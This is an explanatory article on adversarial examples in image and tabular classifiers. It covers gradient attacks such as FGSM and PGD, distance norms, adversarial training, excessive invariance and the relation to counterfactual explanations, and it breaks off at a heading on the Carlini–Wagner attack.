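# Adversarial attacks as gradient descent on the input, and what the closest misclassified input reveals about a model

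## Adjusting the input instead of the weights

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, even though its true class is the same. The input is usually a photograph. The altered copy looks almost identical to a person, but an image classifier that labels the original correctly mislabels the copy, often with high confidence. The difference between the two images is called the perturbation, written δ, and a procedure that searches for one is called an attack. Most attacks use the same calculation that trains a model, but apply it to the model's input instead of its weights.

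A classifier is a function f(x; θ). The input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and θ stands for the weights, the model's adjustable numbers. A large network has many millions of them. The function returns a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and the class with the highest logit is the model's answer. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest logits tie, and an input that crosses it changes class. If a two-class model only multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, the boundary is flat. For a deep network, it is a folded surface in thousands of dimensions.

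Training also needs one number for how bad an answer is. This is the loss, L(θ, x, y), where y is the true class. The common choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y, so it is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, ∇θL, lists how fast the loss rises as each weight rises. Training steps the other way, over and over, on many examples:

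θ ← θ − η∇θL

Here η is the size of the step. An attack holds θ fixed and differentiates the same loss with respect to the input:

x ← x + η∇xL

Each pixel becomes slightly brighter or darker, whichever raises the loss. The plus sign makes this gradient ascent, which is equivalent to gradient descent on the negative loss. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer instead descends on the loss for that answer.

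Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in neural networks, supplies both. Suppose the first layer of a network computes, for each of its units k, a weighted sum of the pixels, hₖ = Σⱼ vₖⱼxⱼ + bₖ. Backpropagation starts at the loss and works backwards by the chain rule until it has sₖ = ∂L/∂hₖ, the sensitivity of the loss to each of those sums. One multiplication then remains. The gradient for a weight is

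∂L/∂vₖⱼ = sₖxⱼ

and the gradient for a pixel is

∂L/∂xⱼ = Σₖ sₖvₖⱼ

with a sum because one pixel feeds every unit in the layer. Ordinary training has no use for the second line, since the data are not up for adjustment, but it costs almost nothing extra. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, draws the uncomfortable conclusion that the property which makes a network easy to improve also makes it easy to fool.

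A training step changes the function, and with it the model's answer to every input, while an attack step changes only one input. Because the function stays the same, the search can be used to study a finished model.

### The first searches

Researchers adjusted inputs to study classifiers before they did so to attack them. In *Discriminative Direction for Kernel Classifiers*, Golland (2001) complained that researchers who train a classifier to separate two groups of examples rarely analyse which properties of the data it has captured. Golland's remedy was to compute a direction in the input space that expresses the difference between the groups as the classifier represents it.

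Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, credited that technique as their inspiration and used it to attack classifiers. Their attacker starts from a malicious file and uses gradient descent to lower the classifier's score for "malicious". If a step moves the input too far from the original, a projection returns it to the permitted distance. They tested this on PDF files, which they represented by counts of about 100 keywords. The attacker could only add keywords, because deleting content tends to corrupt a PDF. Against a linear support vector machine, a classifier with a flat boundary, 5 to 10 additions let almost every malicious file escape detection.

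Neural networks looked much more robust in the same test because their output was so flat far from the boundary that the gradient was close to zero, and the search stalled after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the search towards typical legitimate files, it succeeded more often. They looked for inputs that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence, rather than the closest misclassified input, because an input that only just crosses the boundary is useless to an attacker if the defender can shift the threshold a little. Someone who wants to understand the model would instead stop the search as soon as the input crosses the boundary.

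Later in 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the weakness in deep networks for image recognition and gave adversarial examples their name. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) recounts the oddities of the discovery, including that people could not tell the altered images from the originals on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Several networks often misclassified the same altered image, even when they had different architectures or training data. Szegedy and colleagues searched for these images with L-BFGS, an optimisation method too slow to run inside a training loop. People guessed that deep networks were vulnerable because they were too non-linear or had overfitted.

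### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the reverse: the networks were too linear. The proposal came with a very cheap attack. Close to x, the loss is approximately its current value plus a slope for each pixel. Write gᵢ for the slope ∂L/∂xᵢ. Then

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ δᵢgᵢ

Now limit each pixel to a change of at most ε, the budget. (This limits the ℓ∞ norm of δ, its largest single entry; under a limit on straight-line length the best step would follow the gradient itself.) The pixels do not interact in the sum, so each can take its best value separately: +ε where the slope is positive, −ε where it is negative. The whole attack is therefore

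x′ = x + ε · sign(∇xL)

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It needs one backward pass. A reader who goes to the original will find Goodfellow and colleagues linearising the loss "around the current value of θ", which is confusing, since the expansion is in x. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used collection of attacks, has the expansion right and then omits the sign function from its printed formula.

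Such small changes matter because their effects add up across pixels. Suppose a model computes a linear score in which every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Raising each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowering each pixel with a negative weight by 0.01 increases the score by 0.0001 per pixel. This adds 0.01 to the score of a 100-pixel image and 1 to the score of a 10,000-pixel image. If both images start at −0.5, on the negative side of the boundary, the smaller one ends at −0.49 and the larger one crosses to +0.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, typically moving the larger image's score by only about 0.01. A model can therefore tolerate a good deal of camera noise and still fail on a fainter pattern that lines up with its weights.

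For a linear classifier the method is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, the simplest such model, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it had an error rate of 1.6%. With ε = 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, the error rate rose to 99%. The perturbation was the sign of each weight, and they remark that a human observer would not readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7. A maxout network, a type of neural network then popular, classified all ten digits and got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is plainly visible, but the digits stay legible because each pixel is in effect either ink or no ink. A much smaller change can be enough for photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues showed an ImageNet picture whose predicted class changed at ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image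 can record.

### How much linearity explains

The main evidence for the linearity explanation is that such a crude step works at all. Failures also span wide regions rather than isolated pockets. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit along the FGSM direction, the logits changed almost linearly with ε, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of ε. If the direction matters more than the exact point, and if different models learn similar weights from similar data, then a perturbation made for one model should often work on another. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by passing the maxout network's adversarial examples to two other models. When both the maxout network and the other model erred, a linear softmax classifier gave the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near particular points,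 did so 54.3% of the time.

The arithmetic about pixels assumes that the weights stay at 0.01 as the image grows. If a model instead spread the same total weight over more pixels, a larger image would be no easier to attack. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained networks are easier to fool on larger images. They shrank every picture in three image collections to four sizes from 64×64 to 400×400 and trained separate networks at each size, 192 in all. They then measured the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, that figure fell between the smallest and largest sizes by a factor of about 6 for photographs of food and more than 20 for pictures sorted by the AI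 generator that had produced them. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on the food pictures, the figures work out to a typical change of just under one grey level out of 255 at the smallest size and about a third of a level at the largest. More pixels therefore do make the search easier, as the linear argument leads one to expect, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks is responsible.

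*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves that, with high probability, one gradient step on the input flips the sign of the output of a two-layer network with random weights. The step need only be about 1/√d as long as the input, where d is the number of input values. With 10,000 values, that is about a hundredth of the input's length. Because these networks are untrained, training cannot be the only cause of adversarial examples.

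Taken strictly, though, the explanation is false. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the input space into regions and are exactly linear inside each one. If local linearity fully explained adversarial examples, an image and its FGSM counterpart should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks (2019)* reports that they lie in different ones, and that a line in the FGSM direction meets significantly more non-linearity than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. That seems right for the strict version but too strong for a looser one, because a path can pass through many regions whose slopes nearly agree, and the small contributions still add up. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out a fact that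 is harder to reconcile with the looser version, which is that attacks that take many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time, beat FGSM. If the loss were linear, the gradient would be the same at every step and the extra steps would gain nothing. So linearity in many dimensions is probably sufficient for adversarial examples, but it probably isn't what produces the closest ones in a real network.

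Salvatore and colleagues found that, as of March 2026, there was no consensus on what causes adversarial examples. They suggest the cause is the very high dimension of the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to each class. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that the cause is the overlap between features when a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

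### Training on the worst case

FGSM takes little computation, which made it practical to combine altering inputs and updating weights in one training procedure. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on an equal mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM-altered inputs, recomputing the alterations as the weights changed. The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained with random noise of the same size still had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%. But when the adversarially trained network made mistakes, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

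Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the definition that has stuck:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For a given example (x, y), the inner maximum is the highest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause. E averages this worst case over the data, and the outer minimization chooses the weights that make this average as low as possible. An attack tries to solve the inner problem, and FGSM tries to do so in one step. In practice, each round of training runs an attack on a batch of examples, replaces them with the altered versions, and then takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights. If the attack found the exact maximum, a low average loss would guarantee that no permitted perturbation fools the model on typical data. But an attack can't prove that the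 loss it finds is the highest, so the strength of the guarantee depends on how well the attack searches.

Mądry and colleagues used a multi-step attack for the inner problem and reached 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies (2024)* reports that the best figure by 2024 was 73.71%, against a stronger set of attacks. It also reports signs that accuracy under attack would level off even with more computing power.

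### A search without an attacker

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness (2019)*, a guide to testing defences, gives three reasons to study adversarial attacks. The first, and the obvious one, is security. The other two, which apply even when there is no attacker, are to learn how a system behaves in the worst case and to measure an aspect of progress towards human-level abilities that ordinary accuracy does not capture.

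Both reflect a gap between the function people intended, which assigns every image the class they would assign, and the function training produced. A test set compares the two on a sample of naturally occurring inputs, where a good model nearly always agrees with people. That leaves almost all of the input space unexamined, including most of the immediate neighbourhood of each test image. An attack searches that neighbourhood for disagreement by following the model's gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues compared what such searches had exposed to a Potemkin village, a façade that convinces only visitors who keep to the planned route. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* warns that people may believe they have trained a machine to recognise birds when it has learned some strange set of images that excludes many obvious birds and includes many obvious non-birds.

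The fact that the loss rises in a certain direction is, as the essay puts it, "at best only the start of a real explanation" of a disagreement. A computer can detect that the loss went up and the answer changed, but it cannot confirm by itself that it has found an adversarial example, because whether the new answer is wrong depends on what the altered image shows. If an attack is allowed to change the image enough, it can turn a picture of a bird into a clear picture of a bicycle, and "bicycle" is then the correct answer.

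## Defining a small change and a wrong answer

Before running an attack, the attacker must decide how to measure a change, which inputs to allow, and when an answer counts as wrong. Different decisions can lead to different closest failures for the same model and starting input.

### How the norm picks the perturbation

Take a classifier with only two input values and the score

z(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5

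A linear classifier with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 outputs A when the score is positive and B when it is negative, so its decision boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5. The input x = (3, 4) has a score of 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. A perturbation δ reaches the boundary if it lowers the score by exactly 20, which means 3δ₁ + 4δ₂ = −20. Infinitely many perturbations do that, and the norm determines which is the smallest.

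Under ℓ2, or straight-line distance, the shortest path is perpendicular to the boundary and parallel to the weight vector (3, 4). That vector has length 5, so each unit moved along this path lowers the score by 5. The boundary is 20/5 = 4 units away, at (0.6, 0.8).

The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, so moving the second coordinate as far as the first doesn't increase it. Lowering both by t lowers the score by 7t, so the required drop of 20 gives t = 20/7, or about 2.86, and the point (0.14, 1.14). The fast gradient sign method reaches the same point when its step size is 20/7.

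The ℓ1 norm measures the size of a change as the sum of the absolute changes to each coordinate. Changing x₂ by one unit can lower the score by 4, while changing x₁ by one unit can lower it by only 3, so the smallest change that reaches the boundary alters only x₂. The nearest boundary point is (3, −1), at a distance of 5.

| Norm minimised | Boundary point | Size in ℓ2 | Size in ℓ∞ | Size in ℓ1 |
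|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 4 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| ℓ∞ | (0.14, 1.14) | 4.04 | 2.86 | 5.71 |
| ℓ1 | (3, −1) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each point wins in its own column and loses in the other two. The distances 4, 2.86 and 5 are in different currencies, so it would be meaningless to say that the model is least robust under ℓ∞ because 2.86 is the smallest number. (At all three points the classes tie, and the answer changes only a hair further on.)

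Each norm makes a different assumption about what counts as a small change. ℓ∞ treats a slight change to every pixel as no larger than a slight change to one, so it allows faint patterns spread over a whole image but rules out a single bright dot. ℓ2 permits a few larger changes but gives them more weight, so doubling the change to one pixel counts as much as making the original change to four. ℓ1 counts every unit of change equally wherever it falls, which favours concentrating the change where the model responds most. ℓ0 counts the changed coordinates and ignores how far they move, so in the example it cannot distinguish (3, −1) from (−3.67, 4).

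All four also treat one unit as the same size of change in every coordinate, which is reasonable for pixels but not for a table of facts about people. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average, entrance exam score (LSAT) and race. They then searched for the smallest change that would give each student an average prediction. One student had a grade-point average of 3.7 and an LSAT score of 48. Under plain ℓ2, the closest alternative had a grade-point average of −1.6 and an LSAT score of 45.9. Grade-point averages span only a few points and exam scores span dozens, so a fall of five grade points counted as a modest change. When Wachter and colleagues scaled each variable by its spread in the data, the search returned a grade-point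 average of 3.5 and an LSAT score of 33.1. With ℓ1, and each variable divided by its median absolute deviation (its typical distance from the median), the search changed only the LSAT score, to 32.4, which makes this result the simplest explanation of the three.

### Inputs that cannot exist

A grade-point average of −1.6 is impossible, whatever the norm. The same search assigned students a race of 0.3 or −0.4, although the data code race only as 0 for "white" or 1 for "black". Limiting the values to between 0 and 1, as attacks on images usually do, removes the negative numbers but leaves the fractions. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran the search twice, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the closer result. This search always changed the black students' race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. It never changed the white students' race,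 but that isn't evidence that race was irrelevant to their predictions, since the closest alternative reveals only some of the things a decision depends on.

Such limits can move the closest failure further away but never closer. If the two inputs of the linear classifier cannot be negative, (3, −1) is not allowed. The best ℓ1 perturbation then lowers x₂ to 0 and x₁ to 1.67, a distance of 5.33. If the inputs must also be whole numbers, as stored pixel values are, the nearest inputs with a different answer are (0, 1) and (1, 0), both at distance 6. Ignoring the limits can therefore make the model seem more fragile than it is in use.

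Images pose a harder problem because norms ignore how the changed pixels are arranged. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, pasted a pineapple over the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph. They then added imperceptible random noise of the same ℓ2 length to the original photograph. A classifier should change its answer for the pineapple and keep it for the noise, but any ℓ2 budget that includes one change also includes the other.

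Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the true classes if every input is closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another. They prove that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because with an aligned distance and one labelled example of each class, you could classify any new image perfectly by picking the nearest example. A norm is therefore always an approximation that works better for some changes than for others.

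### When the answer should have changed

Let f(x) be the model's answer and O(x) the true class, which in practice means the class people would assign. The model makes a mistake on the altered input x + δ if f(x + δ) ≠ O(x + δ). Nearly all attacks instead check whether f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), which is easier, and rely on the small budget to keep the true class the same.

The linear example shows how that can go wrong. Suppose that people look only at the second coordinate and assign A if it is above 1 and B if it is below. The model switches to B just past (0.6, 0.8), the closest boundary point in ℓ2, and B is correct there. The search has found the smallest change that switches the model's answer, but not an adversarial example. Just past the ℓ∞ solution, (0.14, 1.14), people would still assign A, so the model's answer of B is wrong.

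At (3, 0.9), the true class is B, but the model's score is 7.6 and it still predicts A. This input is only 3.1 from the start in ℓ2, closer than any point on the model's boundary. A search for a changed prediction will never report it, and the error would count as a success under a certificate that the prediction stays constant within a distance of 3.9.

This opposite failure, in which the meaning changes and the answer does not, is called excessive invariance. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, demonstrated it exactly with an invertible image classifier, whose final layer holds enough information to reconstruct the input. Some of the numbers in that layer serve as the logits, and the classifier ignores the rest. Jacobsen and colleagues combined the logits from one image with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network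 backwards. The results looked like the second image, yet all 1,000 ImageNet logits were identical to those of the first. The classifier's error rate was 29.5%, similar to that of ordinary networks of the time, so the fault did not come from an unusually poor model. A gradient search that matched the logits approximately produced the same effect in a ResNet-152, a standard network that cannot be inverted.

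Jacobsen and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss. It rewards the logits for carrying enough information to predict the training labels, but once a few features suffice, it doesn't push the network to use the others. To fix this, they train a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers and penalise the main network whenever that classifier succeeds.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) uses one method to find both adversarial examples and invariances. To find an adversarial example, it changes a unit's response as much as possible while changing the image as little as possible. To map invariance, it changes the image's representation as much as possible while keeping the response constant. Salvatore and colleagues measured how much room a standard network trained on CIFAR-10 leaves for such changes. They generated many images, each by starting from random noise and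 raising the probability of one class until it passed 90%. By one measure of dimension, these images spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while natural images of a class filled about 10, so nearly all the images that the network confidently classifies as cats would not look like cats to a person.

### The price of a budget that is too large

Jacobsen and colleagues set no limit on the size of the change, but Tramèr and colleagues did, partly because the idea is trivial without one, since any misclassified photograph then counts as a huge, meaning-changing alteration of some other photograph that the model labels the same way. They worked with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where altering 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5. Their procedure finds the nearest training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and copies parts of the difference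 into the original. Forty people then labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

The automatic procedure succeeded on 37% of 100 digits when it could change each pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers altered digits by hand under the same limit and succeeded on 88% of 50.

They tried these images on a network with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of test digits, no perturbation within 0.4 could change its answer. The proof is correct, but on the handmade images the network's answers matched people's only 12% of the time, about the rate of guessing, because its answers stayed the same when the digits changed. On automatically altered images with changes of up to 0.3, where people had changed their answer, an undefended network's answer matched the new one 33% of the time. The answers of a network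 adversarially trained on changes of up to 0.3 never matched the new ones.

The large budget of 0.4 explains only part of the trouble. Each input has a smallest change that alters its true class, so a model trained to keep its answer under every change within a larger budget is trained to give some wrong answers. But Tramèr and colleagues found that even training with budgets below 0.1 made networks more excessively invariant than an undefended one. They suggest that MNIST itself contributes to the problem. Its digits are so clean and centred that crude features, such as how many pixels exceed half brightness, predict the class and survive large perturbations. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem but did not remove it.

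*Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (Dong and Qin, November 2026) shows that the same loss can appear even when the permitted changes provably preserve the answer. It studied networks that mark which edges of a graph belong to its minimum spanning tree, the edges that connect every point with the lowest total weight. Attaching an extra piece of graph through one edge cannot change whether any original edge belongs to the tree, because no loop passes through the connection. Attaching it through two edges can, and an exact algorithm determines when it does, so the study needs no human labels.

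Three kinds of training against the harmless attachments cut the rate of wrongly changed answers from 2.91% to between 0.52% and 2.02%. They also cut the rate at which the network responded to the two-edge attachments from 97.6% to between 66.0% and 79.0%, because the network had learned to ignore attachments whether or not they were harmless. Other tests did not reveal this loss. Accuracy on unaltered graphs barely changed, and the network still responded about 99.5% of the time when lowering the weight of an existing edge changed the answer.

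Dong and Qin also found a way to avoid the trade-off. When they ran the ordinarily trained network separately on each part of the graph that would stay connected if any single edge or point were removed, the wrong changes disappeared and both responses remained. So a network can be robust without losing sensitivity. Anyone who tests for one should still test for the other, using edits that change the meaning but resemble the harmless ones.

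### The same search as an explanation

Wachter and colleagues changed the law students' records to explain decisions, and had no interest in fooling the network. A counterfactual explanation is a close alternative input that would have received a different decision. Their standard illustration is a person with an income of £30,000 whom a bank refuses a loan, and who would have received it with an income of £45,000. To find the alternative x′, they hold the weights fixed and solve

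min over x′, max over λ of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model's numerical score, y′ is the desired score and d is the distance. In practice they raise λ until the score is close enough to y′. They point out that this objective is almost the same as an attack's, and call the smallest adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name".

A list of 10,000 imperceptible pixel changes does not explain a decision the way telling someone to earn £15,000 more does. Wachter and colleagues offer two reasons. Standard attacks use distance measures that favour tiny changes to many variables. The altered images also seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they do not describe a possible world.

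Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both. Some attacks change a single pixel, the sparsest possible change, yet explain nothing. Adversarial images can also belong to a possible world, since people have printed them, photographed the prints with poor cameras and fooled classifiers with the photographs. Browne and Swift argue that a change's value as an explanation depends on whether the input's coordinates mean anything to people, as income does and the redness of one pixel does not. On their view, a counterfactual explanation of an image classifier would have to refer to something inside the network that people can name, such as a unit that responds to hubcaps.

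Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, replies that the type of data does not cleanly separate counterfactuals from adversarial examples. Researchers have produced meaningful counterfactuals for images, and inconspicuous attacks on tabular data that alter only columns an expert would consider irrelevant. Freiesleben proposes two other differences. An adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly. A counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original, while an adversarial example need only be close enough.

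Suppose a bank rejects a loan applicant who would have been approved with a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding debt. The application with those changes is a counterfactual, and the bank might be right to approve it. Now suppose the applicant gets the loan by claiming to own two pets that do not exist. Nothing relevant to repayment has changed, so the approval is a mistake and the false application is an adversarial example. A counterfactual used to explain the rejection should stay close to the original application, because any unnecessary change looks like a cause. If it also changed the applicant's gender, which had no effect on the decision, the applicant would wrongly conclude that gender mattered to the bank. An attacker isn't trying to explain the decision, so this reason for keeping changes small doesn't apply.

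Freiesleben's best argument uses a perfect classifier, one that gives every input its true class. Such a classifier still has boundaries between classes, so a search could find the closest 9 to a given 3, which would be a sound counterfactual. But the classifier would have no adversarial examples, because it never gives a wrong answer. Counterfactuals and adversarial examples therefore cannot be the same thing, even if one input is often both.

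That seems decisive wherever a true class exists. But Browne and Swift observe that a loan system's decision determines who gets the loan, so nobody can check it against the world as they could a prediction. Without an independent standard of who ought to get a loan, nobody can say whether the invented pets led to a wrong decision or only an odd one.

Papers still differ on what separates an adversarial example from a counterfactual. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) explicitly sets misclassification aside and defines adversarial examples by imperceptibility, which lets it reuse the counterfactuals it generates during training as adversarial examples with almost no extra computation. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) likewise requires that people can perceive the change in a counterfactual. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious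 Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) is closer to Wachter and colleagues and classes the result as an adversarial example if the search leaves the distribution of real data. The true-class condition is the most useful of these criteria for diagnosing a model, because it distinguishes finding a misplaced decision boundary from merely finding a boundary.

### When the two searches coincide

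Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when methods from the two fields return the same input. They compare the search of Wachter and colleagues with two well-known attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Suppose that the score is linear near x, with weights w, and that d is the squared ℓ2 length. If λ now multiplies the distance instead of the error, the best perturbation towards a target score s is

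δ = (s − z(x)) · w / (‖w‖² + λ)

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. For the linear classifier above, with s = 0 and λ = 5, this gives δ = −(20/30)(3, 4) and ends at (1, 1.33). The score there is still 3.33, because the penalty on distance stopped the perturbation short. As λ shrinks to zero, the result moves to (0.6, 0.8), exactly where DeepFool's formula −z(x)w/‖w‖² leads. The methods therefore agree if the model is locally linear, both use ℓ2, the target lies on the boundary and the search reaches it exactly. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, its own trade-off constant must also take the matching value.

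Some methods search through a generative model, a network that turns short codes into realistic data. For these methods, the two objectives are the same if both use the same generator, both encode inputs the same way, and no features have to stay fixed.

Pawelczyk and colleagues compared the perturbations on real records, checking whether the methods ranked features in the same order by how much they changed them. For neural networks trained on data about incomes and defendants' bail, the average rank correlation was between 0.92 and 1.00 when both methods followed gradients or both used a generator. It was between 0.63 and 0.74 when one followed gradients and the other used a generator. How a method searched therefore mattered more than whether its inventors meant it to explain or to attack. But these experiments always used ℓ2 and let every feature change, which excluded the choices that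 Wachter and colleagues relied on to make an explanation readable. In the linear example, ℓ1 would have produced (3, −1) instead.

### Distances from a robust network

If pixel norms are poor stand-ins for what people see, a natural idea is to measure distance inside a network whose features are closer to human perception. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, use a network that has undergone adversarial training. Let hₖ(x) be its activations in layer k and Nₖ their number. For a small change, their distance is approximately

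d(x, x + δ)² ≈ Σₖ ‖hₖ(x + δ) − hₖ(x)‖² / Nₖ

A faint pattern that would fool an ordinary classifier barely alters these activations, so it counts as a very small change, while a change to the shape of an ear counts as a large one. Zaher and colleagues measure distance along a path of generated images. They first find the shortest path they can from the original image to a real example of the target class. They then move the endpoint closer to the original, as long as the classifier under study still assigns it to the target class.

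On photographs of animal faces, the new method's images were 0.17 from the originals by a perceptual measure based on robust features, while the best rival's were 0.53 away. Another score measures whether an image lies among real images of the target class, and positive values are better. The new method scored 0.74 and its closest rival 0.05. REVISE, a rival that penalises pixel distance, produced the images closest to the originals in ℓ2, at 0.73 against 1.14 for the new method, but they scored −0.48 for resembling the target class and were adversarial. Zaher and colleagues disagree with Browne and Swift and conclude that a suitable distance can make the result an explanation rather than an attack.

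The gain is probably real, but it is hard to attribute to the distance alone. The new method also starts from a genuine example of the target class, which the competing methods do not, and the measures that show its largest advantage also come from robust networks, though different ones. A cleaner comparison in the same work changes only the distance used to connect two fixed images. The robust network's distance gave smooth transitions, while pixel distance and an ordinary network's features gave blends and sudden jumps.

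The robust distance also has a drawback for someone studying a model's failures, because it steers the search away from the faint patterns to which an ordinary classifier is unusually sensitive. The result is a better picture of how a cat would have to change to become a dog, but much of that picture comes from the generator and the robust network, and it may not show the particular weakness of the classifier under study. A pixel norm is often more useful for finding where the classifier departs from human vision, because it models human vision less closely.

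## Searching for the closest misclassified input

Once an attacker has chosen a norm and a set of valid inputs, finding the closest misclassified input is a minimisation problem:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ being valid

Finding the closest misclassified input is the minimum-norm problem, which asks for the smallest change δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y, where f(x) is the model's answer and y is the correct label. For a deep network, this problem has no closed-form solution. Gradient descent can't use the condition f(x + δ) ≠ y directly, because the model's answer is constant until the input crosses the decision boundary, so there is no slope to follow. Attacks therefore replace the condition with a smooth function, usually the loss or the difference between two logits.

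An attack may not find the closest misclassified input. As Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Frontiers*, the distance it returns is an upper bound on the size of the minimal perturbation, so if two attacks return different distances for the same image, the smaller one is the better estimate.

Many attacks instead maximize the loss within a fixed budget ε, which is the inner problem of adversarial training.

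A small example shows how far apart the two answers can be. Take a classifier with two inputs and the score

z(x) = x₁² + 4x₂² − 4

The classifier answers A where the score is positive and B where it is negative, so its decision boundary is an ellipse with B inside. The starting input is (2, 2), with a score of 16, and A is the true class everywhere nearby. The closest boundary point is about (1.39, 0.72), at an ℓ2 distance of 1.419. An attacker who sets a budget of 3 and looks for the most confident mistake ends at the centre of the ellipse, (0, 0), where the score is −4 and the distance is 2.83, about twice the minimum. A budget of 1.41 is too small to reach any mistake. To find the minimum distance with a fixed-budget attack, you have to run it repeatedly with different budgets.

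A minimum-norm attack needs only one run per image to estimate robust accuracy at every budget ε, because you can count the images whose distance exceeds ε. Measuring at many budgets matters when comparing models, because their ranking can depend on the budget. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models at a range of ℓ2 budgets and found that 17 moved by at least five places.

### Projected gradient descent

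Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard fixed-budget attack. It repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps and pulls the input back whenever it strays too far. Under ℓ∞, each step is

x′ ← Π(x′ + α · sign(∇L))

where x′ is the current altered input, ∇L is the gradient of the loss at x′, α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the nearest permitted input. For ℓ∞ the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value, and for ℓ2 it shrinks δ to length ε if δ has grown longer. A further clip keeps pixels between 0 and 1.

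Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, ε is 0.03 and α is 0.01. Four upward steps would take it to 0.54, but the projection holds it at 0.53. If the slope for that pixel changes sign once the other pixels have moved, later steps bring it down. The fast gradient sign method can't make that correction because it takes only one step.

The loss inside the budget has many local maxima, so attackers usually start PGD from several random points and keep the best result. To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around single test images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, but the final inputs were about as far apart as randomly chosen points in the permitted region. The perturbations were nearly at right angles to each other, and some pointed against the gradient at the original image.

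Mądry and colleagues conjectured from the similar losses that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. This nearly held for their own MNIST network, where the best evaluation by 2021 had lowered the accuracy under attack only from the claimed 89.6% to 88.0%. The conjecture is much less reliable for models with gradient masking, because their gradients mislead the search.

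The scattered endpoints are a bigger problem for anyone trying to understand a model. Two PGD runs on the same image can return equally successful perturbations that have almost nothing in common, so the pattern of a single perturbation is weak evidence about the model. PGD works well for adversarial training, which needs many quick attacks at one budget, and for checking a claim about a particular budget, but it is a poor way to locate the boundary.

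### The Carlini–Wagner penalty

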